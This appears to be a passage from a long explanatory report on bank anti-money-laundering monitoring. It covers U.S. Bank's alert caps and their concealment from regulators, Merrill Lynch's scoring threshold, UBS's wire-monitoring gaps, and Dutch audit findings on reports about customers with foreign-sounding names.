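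Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have the staff to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers the tests found would eventually exceed the limits and come up for review. But fewer than half had done so in the small sample examined by the employee who supplied this argument. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to handle. The employee who wrote the minutes left that out, partly because the bank's regulator might ask to see them.

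### What the late reports contained

After its supervisor took action in 2015, the bank re-examined about six months of transactions for each fault, including some 1.7 billion deposit-account transactions and smaller numbers of other kinds. This raised 24,179 alerts that the bank should have reviewed earlier, and it filed 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million.

| What the bank re-examined | Late reports | Value of transactions |
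|---|---|---|
| Alerts lost to caps, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million |
| Transfers through Western Union | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |

The Western Union reports came from a different gap. From 2009 the bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, but its software did not monitor those payments. These reports covered about $28,000 each on average, compared with more than $2 million for each report on high-risk customers and cash vaults. A report yield counts both kinds equally, which is a serious weakness if a bank uses it to decide where to send investigators.

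The overall yield was about 9%, far below the 50% in the bank's own tests. A lower yield was to be expected, since the tests covered only the cases closest to the cutoff and the later review went much further below it. The yield was still about double the industry's 4%, but a bank that has just been in trouble for failing to file reports may well have filed some of these reports defensively. FinCEN says that some described potentially troubling crimes, but it did not say how many led to a prosecution.

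By the same figures, the bank examined about 22,000 of the alerts, or 91%, and found nothing to report. None of the regulators counted the innocent customers behind these alerts or asked how the bank treated them. Leaving alerts unread may have spared innocent customers some trouble, because those among the 57,000 flagged in June 2013 whose alerts nobody opened had no questions to answer about them. If the software had blocked their payments automatically, the lack of review would have hurt them.

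### What the bank kept from its supervisor

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned U.S. Bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the OCC received documents with monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests. Bank officials did not tell the OCC that staffing determined the targets, even when it asked how they managed alerts. The officials deserve most of the blame, but the OCC had much of the evidence years before it acted.

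The OCC also asked for an independent check of SearchSpace in 2008, and again in 2010 after finding that the person who did the first check was also responsible for the system. The bank still did not commission one. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring him that he was not really validating anything. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator insisted.

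When new compliance officials arrived in 2012, the chief compliance officer told them that the OCC knew all about the bank's monitoring practices. In 2013 they drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed alert caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added positive material. That year the former anti-money-laundering officer described the programme to a senior manager as "smoke and mirrors" meant to deceive the OCC.

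The concealment began to fail in February 2014, when the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank. The examiner found evidence that the bank was limiting how many alerts it investigated, but for several months staff who knew about the practice did not fully explain it. The bank's new chief risk officer then brought in outside lawyers, who reported to the OCC that November. The caps might have lasted longer under an examiner without that background.

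In February 2018 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies but agreed to defer the case for two years. Its announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, puts the payment under that agreement at $528 million, including $75 million to the OCC. With the amounts due to FinCEN and the Federal Reserve, the total was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*.

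In March 2020 FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and that he had received memos about the overstretched staff. The penalty was much smaller than the bank's, but it gave compliance managers elsewhere a personal reason to act on such memos.

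### Merrill Lynch and the 20-point line

U.S. Bank stopped testing below its alert threshold. Merrill Lynch's parent, Bank of America, continued such tests but left its threshold unchanged for years, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokerages. Merrill relied on its parent's monitoring but remained legally responsible for filing its own reports.

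Bank of America used software called Event Processor to collect suspicious "events" raised by automated systems or employees. The software combined related events into groups and gave each group a risk score. A group that scored 20 points or more became a case, which investigators reviewed. If a group scored lower, related events added later could raise its score. If it had not become a case after 13 months, its 13-month-old events "retired" without any investigation, and the newer ones formed a new group.

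Suppose, using invented point values, that a customer makes a series of cash deposits worth 8 points in January and a large round-sum transfer worth 7 points in June. The group now has 15 points, so nobody reviews it. Another 7-point transfer the following January would bring it to 22 and make it a case. If the customer waited until March, the deposits would already have retired, and the two transfers would total only 14. A launderer who spread out his activity could therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely, even if he knew nothing about the scoring.

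Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups that scored below 20 points and estimated how many would lead to a report. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some of these groups had high yields, in some instances higher than those of groups above the cut-off. Bank of America lowered the cut-off only in December 2023. It also reviewed old groups, and Merrill filed what the SEC calls "numerous" late reports.

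The SEC says the unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars, including transfers with no apparent business purpose and cash transactions that looked like structuring. Some of it was in the accounts of people who had been the subject of earlier reports. Merrill paid $7.5 million and received a censure. Bank of America told Private Banker International that it maintains "rigorous anti-money laundering practices" and continually improves its systems. The SEC did not publish the yields or the number of late reports, so the finding shows the direction of the error but not its size.

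Merrill had left a wrong number uncorrected before. The SEC (2023) found that its corporate group had for about a decade used a $25,000 threshold for reporting suspicious activity, when the legal threshold was $5,000. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, said that Merrill had failed to file nearly 1,500 reports as a result.

### What 1,000 reviews can buy

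Suppose that cases just above the line yield 4 reports per 100 reviews, and a group below it yields 9. If investigators move 1,000 reviews from the cases just above the line to the group below it, they lose 40 reports and gain 90, a net increase of 50 with the same staff. Reviews that end without a report fall from 960 to 910, so slightly fewer people have their accounts examined for nothing.

Lowering the cut-off is a cruder way to reach the same cases. Suppose the 1,000 productive cases have the same scores as 9,000 others that yield only 1 report per 100. A lower cut-off would admit all 10,000, producing 180 reports, or 1.8 per 100, and requiring ten times as many reviews as the productive cases alone. It would be better to change the points so that the productive cases score above 20 and the rest do not. When a group below the cut-off has a higher yield than cases above it, the scoring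 has ranked them in the wrong order, and moving the cut-off alone can't fix that.

The numbers are illustrative and treat every report as equally valuable. On that assumption, a firm gets the most from its investigators when the last cases they review of each kind produce reports at about the same rate. It can check this only by reviewing some cases above and below its cutoff for review.

### Why the cut-off matters more than the reviewer

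The share of reportable activity that a firm catches is the share that clears the cut-off, multiplied by the share of those cases that reviewers recognise. If 40% of reportable cases clear the cut-off and reviewers recognise 90% of them, the firm catches 36%. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 40%, because better training or a third level of review can't recover a case that never reaches a person. If the firm instead changed its cut-off so that 60% of reportable cases cleared it, the same reviewers would catch 54%.

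A firm can also find its reviewers' mistakes more easily than the suspicious cases that fall below its alert cut-off, because a manager can reopen a closed alert and ask why an investigator closed it, while a case below the cut-off has no file to reopen. A firm that tracks only its yield, the share of reviewed alerts that prove suspicious, can be misled, because if its scores are any good, a higher cut-off raises the yield while the firm misses more. The usual remedy is below-threshold testing, which reviews a sample of cases under the cut-off, but Merrill's case shows that this is not enough unless somebody has to act on the results.

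U.S. Bank's treatment of Scott Tucker shows that reviewers can fail as well. Tucker ran an illegal lending business that took in more than $2 billion, most of it through accounts at the bank. In April 2011 SearchSpace raised an alert on his brother's account, and an analyst sent questions to the branch. An employee there replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer" because the relationship was valuable. With the 30-day deadline for a report approaching, the analyst closed the alert without an answer. Later that year, after press reports about Tucker, an investigator wrote that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of his accounts, but another $176 million from his business came into the bank, and it filed no report until prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013.

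In the Tucker case, the software worked as intended and the procedure required a person to ask questions. But the analyst could not make anyone answer before the deadline, so the review was largely a formality. Prosecutors could still reconstruct what happened because the file showed who had asked what, which is not possible for the wire alerts that the bank never opened.

### Does a consent order clear a backlog?

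After a failure like these, regulators often use a consent order, in which a firm accepts findings and usually promises to fix the problems. UBS Financial Services, the brokerage that paid $125 million in August 2026, had signed one with FinCEN in December 2018. FinCEN had found that the firm did not adequately monitor wire transfers in foreign currencies and had too few compliance staff. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, the shortage had led to a backlog of cases. The later failure mainly involved wires that the software did not properly monitor, but it also included new backlogs.

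UBS had told FinCEN that a new automated system would be in place by mid-2019. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) found that senior executives knew within weeks of the 2018 order that the firm would miss that date, but did not tell FinCEN. The system arrived in March 2021, delayed partly by the high number of alerts it raised during calibration.

Until then UBS monitored wires from its commodities accounts with a manual report. Staff followed a dozen steps to query four systems and paste the results into a spreadsheet. They ran the report once a quarter at best, and two runs covered nearly all of 2019. Alerts therefore piled up, and the firm could not clear them until it hired and trained more people. The spreadsheet also undercounted the value of customers' wires for about two years, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised alerts did not.

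Some of the alerts from this report were for wires from other types of accounts, which had got into the spreadsheet by mistake. Staff closed these alerts without investigation as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". The firm was not monitoring those wires properly elsewhere, and nobody checked whether it was.

The new system also had gaps. UBS had connected it to an incomplete data feed, and when a payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", wires with the new label stopped reaching it. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign currency wires were missing and about another 12% lacked details of the other party. According to FINRA, the system left out about a third of the wires for retail accounts approved for a type of currency trading. UBS's monthly performance reports found no problem because no one was responsible for tracing the data back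 to its source, and the reports gave no information about wires that had never reached the system.

UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion between January 2019 and June 2023. It admitted this to FinCEN but neither admitted nor denied FINRA's findings. A consultant later reviewed the period, which led to late reports. Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case* cites an SEC figure of about $250 million for the transactions in those reports. FinCEN learned of the missed deadline only through its own follow-up investigation.

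U.S. Bank did much better after its 2015 consent order with the OCC. It replaced SearchSpace, spent more than $200 million on improvements and by 2018 employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, up from about 30 in 2012. The OCC ended the order in November 2018, and *Agency ends U.S. Bancorp scrutiny*, in the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, described this as a sign that regulators accepted the new measures. The end of the order doesn't show how much the new system misses, but the bank had clearly dealt with the staff shortage that led to the caps.

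So an order can work, though two cases are too few to show why one did and the other did not. The size of the penalty is plausibly part of the reason. UBS paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018, a small sum for a global bank's brokerage, while U.S. Bank faced criminal charges and penalties more than 40 times as large. Follow-up probably matters as much. Merrill settled with the SEC over missing reports in 2017 and again in July 2023, but its parent kept the 20-point line until five months after the second settlement.

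The 2026 order relies less on UBS's own assurances. FinCEN can reject the consultant who will review the firm's programme, and that consultant must test a sample of high-risk customers before and after UBS repairs the programme. UBS must send FinCEN quarterly progress reports, and it can have up to $15 million of the penalty waived if it completes the work and spends at least that much on it. Another consultant is searching past wire transfers for activity that UBS should have reported, and the results are due by the end of January 2027.

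## Who gets flagged: Dutch banks and customers with foreign-sounding names

The settlements with U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch contain little information about who gets flagged, but Dutch government auditors have looked at names. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown results"), a 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined a sample of money-laundering reports from eight banks. In that sample, 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname, although only about 28% of people in the Netherlands were born abroad or have a parent who was.

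The auditors saw signs of discrimination in this gap. Whether they were right depends on how they counted and whether the banks had a good reason to report these customers more often.

### How the auditors counted

Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions to the financial intelligence unit, which decides which of them are suspicious. Most EU countries require banks to report only suspicious transactions. A Dutch bank can therefore file a report after less investigation, and the report is a weaker accusation against the customer. Dutch banks filed nearly 250,000 reports in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024.

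The auditors sampled 1,015 reports from 2023, divided among the eight banks roughly according to size. They included only reports that a bank had filed on its own judgement, not those the law requires automatically, for instance for transactions above a set amount. About 56% of the sample concerned suspected money laundering and 36% fraud.

They then checked the surnames in 217 of the money-laundering reports and classed 134 (61.8%) as foreign-sounding. By their percentages, the sample contained about 570 money-laundering reports, so they checked fewer than four in ten. They did not explain how they chose the 217 or decided which names sounded foreign. The English summary from the Netherlands Court of Audit gives the 61.8% as a share of the reports "examined", which a reader could easily take to mean all 1,015.

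Most of the foreign-sounding names were linked to the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They were especially common in reports about people who worked in health and social care, prostitution, car dealing, transport, trade and gambling, and less common in reports about cryptocurrency trading.

The reports are state secrets, so the auditors wrote fictional ones modelled on those they had read. In one, a woman receives €153 from relatives in 14 small payments and tells the bank the money is for an operation for a sister in Iraq. She sends no documents and stops answering questions, so the bank closes her account and reports her. In another, a man deposits €19,000 in cash and says it came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that cash gifts are customary in his culture, but reports him because it cannot rule out money laundering.

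If these examples are typical, banks are reporting what they cannot verify, as the Wolfsberg Group's members said they do. This puts people who get money from relatives or in cash at a disadvantage, because they have fewer documents to show. Banks could therefore report some groups more often than others even if every reviewer treated every customer alike.

### How solid is the 61.8%?

If the 217 reports were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.618 × 0.382 / 217), or about 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 55% to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger, because banks sometimes file many reports in one day and can report the same customer more than once. The formula also doesn't account for how the 217 reports were chosen, which is unexplained.

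The comparison figure of 27.8% is less precise than it looks because it measures origin, whereas the auditors classified names. They took it from official statistics, adding the 16.2% of the population born abroad, the 5.3% with two foreign-born parents and the 6.3% with one. Many people from Suriname or Flanders have names that sound Dutch, as do many children with a Dutch father and a foreign mother, but the grandchildren of Turkish migrants may have Turkish names and still count as being of Dutch origin.

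The table shows how much this matters, using 61.8% for *r*, the share of reports about people with foreign-sounding names, and several values for *b*, their share of the population. Banks report people with such names [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*] times as often as other people.

| Assumed share of population with a foreign-sounding surname | Reporting rate compared with everyone else |
|---|---|
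| 20% | 6.5 times as high |
| 27.8% (the auditors' comparison) | 4.2 times as high |
| 35% | 3.0 times as high |
| 45% | 2.0 times as high |

Even if nearly half the population had a foreign-sounding name, banks would still be reporting those people twice as often as everyone else. The auditors put the share at 27.8%, which means banks reported them about 3.2 to 5.6 times as often, allowing only for sampling error. The gap is therefore too large to be explained by how the auditors sorted names, unless they sorted them very badly.

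A more serious doubt is what the auditors counted. They say they checked whether people with foreign-sounding names appeared in the reports, but they describe the result as the share of reports *about* such a person. Many reports name several people. If 27.8% of people have a foreign-sounding name and a report names three people at random, the chance that at least one has such a name is 1 − 0.722³, or about 62%. That would match the auditors' figure without any over-reporting.

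This probably didn't happen. The natural reading of the result is that the auditors looked at the customer whom the bank was reporting. People named in the same report are also often relatives or business partners with similar backgrounds, so chance alone would produce a lower figure than 62%. But the auditors could have removed the doubt with one sentence in their methods annex.

The right comparison would also be with the customers of these eight banks, which the auditors did not name. Some small banks in the Netherlands, such as the Turkish-owned Yapi Kredi and GarantiBank, may well have many customers with Turkish names. But the auditors gave larger banks more weight, so a small bank like these could not have changed the total much.

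### Mosques, churches and restaurants

The auditors also asked three groups of customers about their experience of bank checks between 2020 and mid-2024. They spoke to 149 owners of hospitality businesses, a sector they chose because its large cash flows make money laundering more likely. Of these owners, 70% said their bank had not checked them. Of the measures banks did take, 89% were requests for information, and nearly half of those requests followed a cash deposit. The owners said a short spoken explanation had satisfied their bank.

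The 70% covers only checks that the owners noticed. One owner had a branch in Turkey and had used the same bank for more than 20 years. He faced repeated questions about his payments there and could no longer answer some of them. His situation resembles that of the invented café owner in Ohio.

The auditors interviewed the umbrella bodies of mosques, Catholic churches, Protestant churches and migrant churches, which are Christian congregations founded by migrants. All four reported checks that had serious consequences. For Catholic and Protestant churches, these were mostly in the past, and banks now mainly asked questions when a church changed its board members. Mosques still got frequent questions about their payments, including domestic payments and those unrelated to cash collections. Migrant churches had trouble opening an account at all.

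Here too the auditors disguised the cases as fictional examples. A mosque's volunteer board sees a letter from the bank a week late and misses the deadline to reply. The bank blocks the account for a month, and board members pay the staff themselves. A church with Venezuelan roots waits a year and a half for an account and meanwhile makes all its payments in cash. In a real case, reported to the finance ministry in a 2022 memo, a bank told a mosque that it could not collect so much money after a prayer service. The board invited the bank to come and watch, but the bank declined.

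These interviews are weaker evidence than the name count. Too few congregations answered the auditors' questionnaire for it to be usable, so the auditors relied on what the umbrella bodies said. They also warned that people who had suffered from checks were more likely to take part. This bias would exaggerate the contrast between mosques and restaurants, because the auditors themselves approached the restaurant owners. It explains less of the contrast between mosques and Catholic or Protestant churches, because the auditors gathered information from all of them in the same way.

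Part of that second contrast arises because Catholic and Protestant churches have moved away from cash collections, which gives banks less to ask them about. But this does not explain why banks asked mosques about domestic payments that involved no cash.

The third group was politically exposed persons, people in prominent public positions whom the law requires banks to check more closely. The auditors surveyed 25 former politicians and 50 senior judges, and about 90% said their bank had checked them. In another of the fictionalised cases, a bank asked a politician's 83-year-old mother to explain an inheritance. The responsible ministers have promised in their reform programmes to make these checks more proportionate. The auditors found it striking that the ministers named no other group, and described politically exposed persons as vocal and influential. Mosques and migrant churches had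 also complained, but they had less influence.

### What customers say about discrimination

The finance ministry had already commissioned a customer survey from KPMG, published as *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024). KPMG questioned 2,498 people who had been in contact with a bank or payment company in the previous two years. About 6% said they had experienced discrimination, and another 3% thought they might have. The table breaks this down by background.

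| Background | Experienced discrimination | Possibly did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Western migrant | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Non-Western migrant | 22% | 10% | 32% |
| Everyone | 6% | 3% | 9% |

KPMG recruited extra survey participants from groups likely to face discrimination and then weighted the answers to match the population, so the raw counts are misleading. The *Database 2012-2024 on anti-Muslim hatred*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reports that 47% of the 264 people who had experienced discrimination had a non-Western background, but this partly reflects whom KPMG recruited. The database's counts by background also add up to only 254.

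In KPMG's survey, people with a non-Western background were about five times as likely as those of Dutch origin to say they had experienced discrimination. This is close to the fourfold gap in the reports, but the two figures measure different things because KPMG asked about every kind of banking service. Among those who said they had experienced discrimination, 20% had been applying for or changing a mortgage, and only 15% had been answering questions about a payment. More of them blamed their age (40%) or their finances (34%) than their migration background or nationality (29%).

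KPMG also stressed that it was measuring perceptions. A customer rejected for a sound financial reason may still feel discriminated against. But perceptions can also understate the problem, because customers seldom see the rules that flagged them. Several interviewees said they suspected discrimination but couldn't be sure, because they didn't know what the bank's software checked for.

The interviews are more useful for showing how checks work in practice. One man said his Russian wife had to explain her relationship with a supermarket and prove that a payment was for groceries. Migrant churches had been advised to put native Dutch people on their boards, and one organisation that did so only on paper was then able to open an account. If this is true, the bank changed its decision when only the names on the board had changed.

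KPMG's experts also described how checks can create the risk they are meant to detect. When a religious organisation cannot open an account, it keeps its donations in cash. Banks treat cash as a sign of money laundering, so if the organisation later tries to deposit the money, it looks more suspicious than if it had had an account from the start. A bank may then cite the cash as a reason for closer checks, even though the organisation holds it partly because of earlier refusals.

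### When the law allows an unequal burden

The law requires banks to look harder at customers who pose a higher risk, but discrimination law limits how they may do this. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or nationality. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others. EU and Dutch law allow indirect discrimination if the rule is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

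The Dutch central bank (DNB) distinguished checks on transfers to a country from checks on people from that country in *Countering discrimination by banks in Wwft-compliance*, its 2024 survey of how banks guard against discrimination when they apply the Wwft, the Dutch anti-money-laundering act. Senegal was on the EU's list of high-risk countries, so a bank had to look more closely at a transfer to Senegal, whoever sent it. But it could not subject a customer who lived and worked in the Netherlands to extra checks just for being Senegalese. The rule on transfers will still affect Senegalese customers more, since they are more likely to have family in Senegal, so it needs a justification.

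The size of the burden also matters. In 2006 the body that is now the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that banks were discriminating indirectly when they used postcodes to decide where to offer mortgages and on what terms. In 2014 the Institute allowed an insurer to use postcodes to set life insurance premiums, partly because the premiums varied little. In 2020 it ruled that the online bank Bunq had discriminated on grounds of religion by refusing business accounts to religious organisations as a category.

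The auditors applied a similar test to the gap in the reports. They accepted that closer checks on some groups could be justified if the checks were based on risk and had been shown to work. But they found that nobody knew whether the Dutch system worked. The ministers had never evaluated its results as a whole, and neither the central bank nor the financial intelligence unit could show how much laundering it prevented or detected. The auditors concluded that a necessary part of the justification was missing.

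This is a good argument for making the banks produce the evidence. A bank that closes accounts and reports customers to the authorities should be able to show why one group is affected more, and customers cannot do so themselves because they never see the data. The argument does less to show that the gap is unjustified, because an evaluation might have found that the banks are targeting the right people.

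The auditors also moved too quickly from judging the system as a whole to judging the difference between groups. A system could catch many launderers and still include a pointless rule that burdens Iraqi families. Banks could also report the right people to a financial intelligence unit that has no time to read the reports. To justify the gap, someone would have to show that the specific rules that cause it find more crime among the people they affect.

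The auditors' interviews help in judging whether account restrictions were necessary. Restaurant owners in a high-risk sector could settle a question about cash with a short conversation, while a mosque could lose access to its account for replying late to a letter. The cases may have differed in ways the auditors could not see, but a bank that accepts a spoken explanation from one cash-based customer needs a reason for not trying it with another.

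### Could risk explain the gap?

One of the two innocent explanations the auditors named is the lists of high-risk countries, which banks must apply along with sanctions law. Several Middle Eastern countries have been on these lists, so they will explain some of the reports about people with Middle Eastern names. They explain reports about people with Eastern European names less well, because the EU's own list includes only countries outside the European Economic Area and so gives a bank no reason to look harder at a Pole or a Romanian. No country list would explain why banks questioned mosques about domestic payments.

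The lists may also have more influence than the law intends. In the fictional case of the woman with the sick sister, the bank saw no transfers to Iraq on her account and learned about Iraq from her answer to its question. A customer who had given the same amount to a relative in Rotterdam would have had no high-risk country to mention.

The other explanation is labour exploitation, whose victims are often migrants. A bank that spots the signs will report payments in their names, which fits the high share of foreign-sounding names in reports about prostitution and transport. One of the fictional reports concerns a Romanian woman whom the bank believes to be a victim of sexual exploitation and whose boyfriend may control her money. Reporting her may be justified, but the bank also closes her account because it cannot rule out laundering. So even where risk explains why a group appears in the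 reports, it may not justify the action the bank then takes.

The auditors did not test other differences that could matter. Recent migrants may be more likely to be paid in cash, send money to relatives or have a short account history, and software could flag all of these without using a name or nationality. Banks would still need to justify such rules.

A gap in the final reports could come from the software's rules, from reviewers who trust some customers' answers less than others', or from a difference in the customers' behaviour. The auditors could not choose between these explanations because they did not examine the banks. They spoke to five banks for background, but did not know what criteria any of them used. Each explanation would need a different remedy. Changing the software's thresholds, for example, would not correct a reviewer's bias.

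### What banks do to check themselves

Surveys by the Dutch central bank (DNB) suggest that few banks have measured the gap themselves, which makes the auditors' ignorance of the banks' criteria matter more. In 2024 DNB questioned 25 banks serving 98% of retail and small-business customers in the Netherlands. Most said that they avoided discrimination by leaving personal characteristics out of their policies, and only a few mentioned the risk of indirect discrimination. Leaving out nationality does not help if the rules use cash deposits, foreign transfers or type of business, which can be proxies for nationality. It can also make a gap harder to find, because a bank that does not record a characteristic cannot easily check how its rules affect people who share it.

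Nearly two-thirds of the banks did not audit for discrimination. Around three-quarters offered staff training on it, but most of that training concerned relations between colleagues. More than half had received no complaints about discrimination in 2022 and 2023, and at nine of the 11 banks that had, these made up less than 1% of all complaints. Since 9% of KPMG's respondents had experienced or suspected discrimination, a bank can conclude very little from a lack of complaints. DNB drew the same conclusion and suggested that banks look for problems in other ways, such as checking samples of recorded phone calls.

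A follow-up by DNB (2025) found that banks had taken important steps since the first survey but still had work to do, particularly on indirect discrimination. Both surveys asked banks what measures they had in place and were not designed to establish whether banks were discriminating, so progress on policies and training is not evidence that the gap in the reports has narrowed.

### The figures that would settle it

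No other country seems to have published a comparable count of the names in its banks' reports. The UC Berkeley brief in the TransUnion case used census data to estimate the effect of name matching, and accounts of Muslim charities losing their bank accounts in Britain and elsewhere describe individual cases. Secrecy is a large part of why such counts are missing. Even the Dutch auditors, who had legal access, had to extract anonymised data at the financial intelligence unit's offices.

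The most useful figure would be the share of reports in each group that turn out to be well founded. If banks apply the same standard of suspicion to everyone, that share should be similar across groups. Suppose banks file 600 reports on people with foreign-sounding names and 400 on others, and the authorities find 24 of the first group and 56 of the second suspicious. The rates are 4% and 14%, which would suggest that banks report the first group on much weaker evidence. If both rates were about 8%, the larger number of reports on the first group would look more like a response to risk.

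For each report in their sample, the auditors recorded whether the financial intelligence unit had later declared it suspicious, but they did not publish the results by type of name. The 217 reports were probably too few to show a difference anyway. In 2023 the number of reports the unit declared suspicious was about 8% of the number it received from all sources, and at that rate only about 17 of the 217 would have been. Detecting a difference between 6% and 11% with reasonable confidence (an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level) would take about 480 reports in each group. Banks now file more than 500 times that many reports in a year, which is enough for such a test.

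The test has two weaknesses. First, the unit classes some reports as suspicious by matching names against police files. If the police look harder at one group, more of the reports about that group will appear well founded. Second, average rates can differ even when banks apply the same standard to doubtful cases in both groups, because one group might include a few blatant launderers who raise its average. Comparing the weakest cases that banks decided to report would therefore help.

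Banks could also find out where the gap arises by comparing the groups at each step: who has an account, who triggers an alert, whose alert a reviewer passes on, and whom the bank reports. They could then check whether the gap remains among customers with similar cash use and foreign payments. They would also need to test activity below the alert threshold in each group, in case they are overlooking launderers with Dutch names. EU privacy law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data and limits what banks may record, but Statistics Netherlands already holds data on where people and their parents were born. If the law allowed it, the agency could link these data to pseudonymised bank records and publish only the totals.

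A bank could test its reviewers by giving them case files that differ only in the customer's name. If they escalated Mr Yilmaz's file more often than Mr de Vries's, no country list or difference in behaviour could explain it. The test would need a few hundred invented files and no sensitive data about real customers.

The Dutch have reason to collect these figures before July 2027, when new EU rules will require their banks to report only suspicious transactions instead of all unusual ones. The financial intelligence unit does not expect the number of reports that banks file on their own judgement to fall. Counting the names before and after the change would show whether a stricter reporting standard narrows the gap between customers with foreign-sounding names and others.

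## What supervisors asked for and what became of the reports

Dutch banks were under heavy pressure to report more when they filed the reports with the high share of foreign-sounding names. Much of that pressure came from their supervisor, the Dutch central bank (DNB). The audit by the Algemene Rekenkamer traced how DNB's demands changed the banks' checks and what the financial intelligence unit did with the reports that followed.

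### Years of repair

ING settled with Dutch prosecutors in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021, each for hundreds of millions of euros, over serious failures to prevent money laundering. DNB also found that many banks were breaking the anti-money-laundering law and put them into repair programmes, in which a bank and DNB agree what the bank must fix and by when.

The auditors read DNB's files on eight banks for 2020 to 2024. Six had received formal measures, such as fines or binding instructions. Most of the repair programmes running in 2020 were still unfinished at the end of 2024 because DNB had repeatedly extended the deadlines, by three to four years in total at most banks. Only two banks had completed their programmes. One had finished too recently for the auditors to judge the result, and DNB had not examined the other since, so nobody knows whether the repairs lasted.

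DNB never evaluated why the programmes overran. Its internal documents suggest that its demands were hard to meet. The law specifies what a bank's customer checks must achieve but leaves the method to the bank, and DNB had not worked out beforehand what would count as compliance.

The eight banks' compliance costs rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7% after inflation. Routine work accounted for a growing share of these costs, so they did not fall as the repair work wound down. In 2024, about a quarter of applications for new accounts were refused or never completed. The auditors traced the rise in incomplete applications to repair programmes at particular banks.

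### Did strict supervision cause needless checks?

DNB thinks its supervision may have led banks to run heavy checks on customers who did not need them. In interviews and internal documents, its staff said that settlements, fines and DNB's strict demands had made banks avoid risk. DNB also blamed the banks' outdated computer systems and uneven expertise, and open legal norms that banks had turned into very detailed internal rules. The auditors added that when DNB gives an example of good practice, a bank may treat it as an obligation, even if it has little to do with that bank's risks.

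The auditors could not test these explanations. DNB's admission is more believable because the fault was its own, but nobody can separate the effect of its supervision from that of the prosecutors' settlements. The finance minister has since cited research that found banks asking customers needless questions, such as how long they had lived in the Netherlands and in which neighbourhood, neither of which the law requires.

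In 2022 DNB published a report, *Van herstel naar balans* ("from repair to balance"), which called for checks in proportion to risk. The auditors then looked for this change in 31 of DNB's examinations and assessments from 2020 to 2024. Only one mentioned that a bank was making unnecessary checks. In 2025, after the period the auditors covered, DNB studied whether banks' checks were proportionate.

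Part of the reason is probably that an examiner who opens a customer file can see at once that a document is missing, but has to know how risky the customer is to see that a question was pointless. The auditors found that when DNB recorded a shortcoming, it did not always make clear how much laundering risk the shortcoming created. DNB's samples were also small, with only five of the 16 examinations that looked at individual files covering more than 20 files.

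DNB's team for checking banks' defences against financial crime had the equivalent of 18 full-time staff in 2020 and 19 in 2024, for more than 80 banks. Examining one large bank in 2020 took nine of them. The repair programmes took so much time that DNB had to leave 11 planned activities out of its 2025 programme. DNB also sends every bank a yearly survey that covers refused applications and closed accounts. It could have learned about needless checks from the answers, but it used them mainly to score each bank's risk.

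### Many reports in one day

The auditors also found reporting peaks, when a bank filed an unusually large number of reports in a short time, often on one day. There are signs that repair programmes caused some of these peaks, because a bank may have had to finish a task by the end of a quarter. The financial intelligence unit confirmed that DNB's examinations sometimes lead to a sudden rise in reports.

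The auditors scored reports for quality from 1 to 6, on criteria such as whether the bank had identified the people involved and explained why it looked at the transaction. They left out fraud reports, most of which were about the victim and not the person who would launder the money. Among the five larger banks, three averaged 4.8 or 4.9, one averaged 3.8 and one 2.7. At one of the country's biggest banks, the average was considerably lower during a peak week than at other times, mainly because the bank had used standard wording with no explanation.

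The auditors wrote fictional examples here too. In the good report, a builder withdraws €50,000 in cash. The bank describes five incoming payments, labelled as parts of a loan, from a lender whose connection to the builder it cannot establish. In the poor report, the bank states only that it has ended the relationship because of unacceptable risks and that it could not prove where the money came from or went. An analyst could investigate the lender in the first report but would have no lead to follow in the second.

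The evidence for the peaks is weaker than the evidence that repair programmes overran. The auditors measured the drop in quality at only one bank, did not publish its size, and inferred its link to deadlines from the timing. Their scores also measure how clearly a bank wrote its report, so a well-written report about an innocent customer could still score 6.

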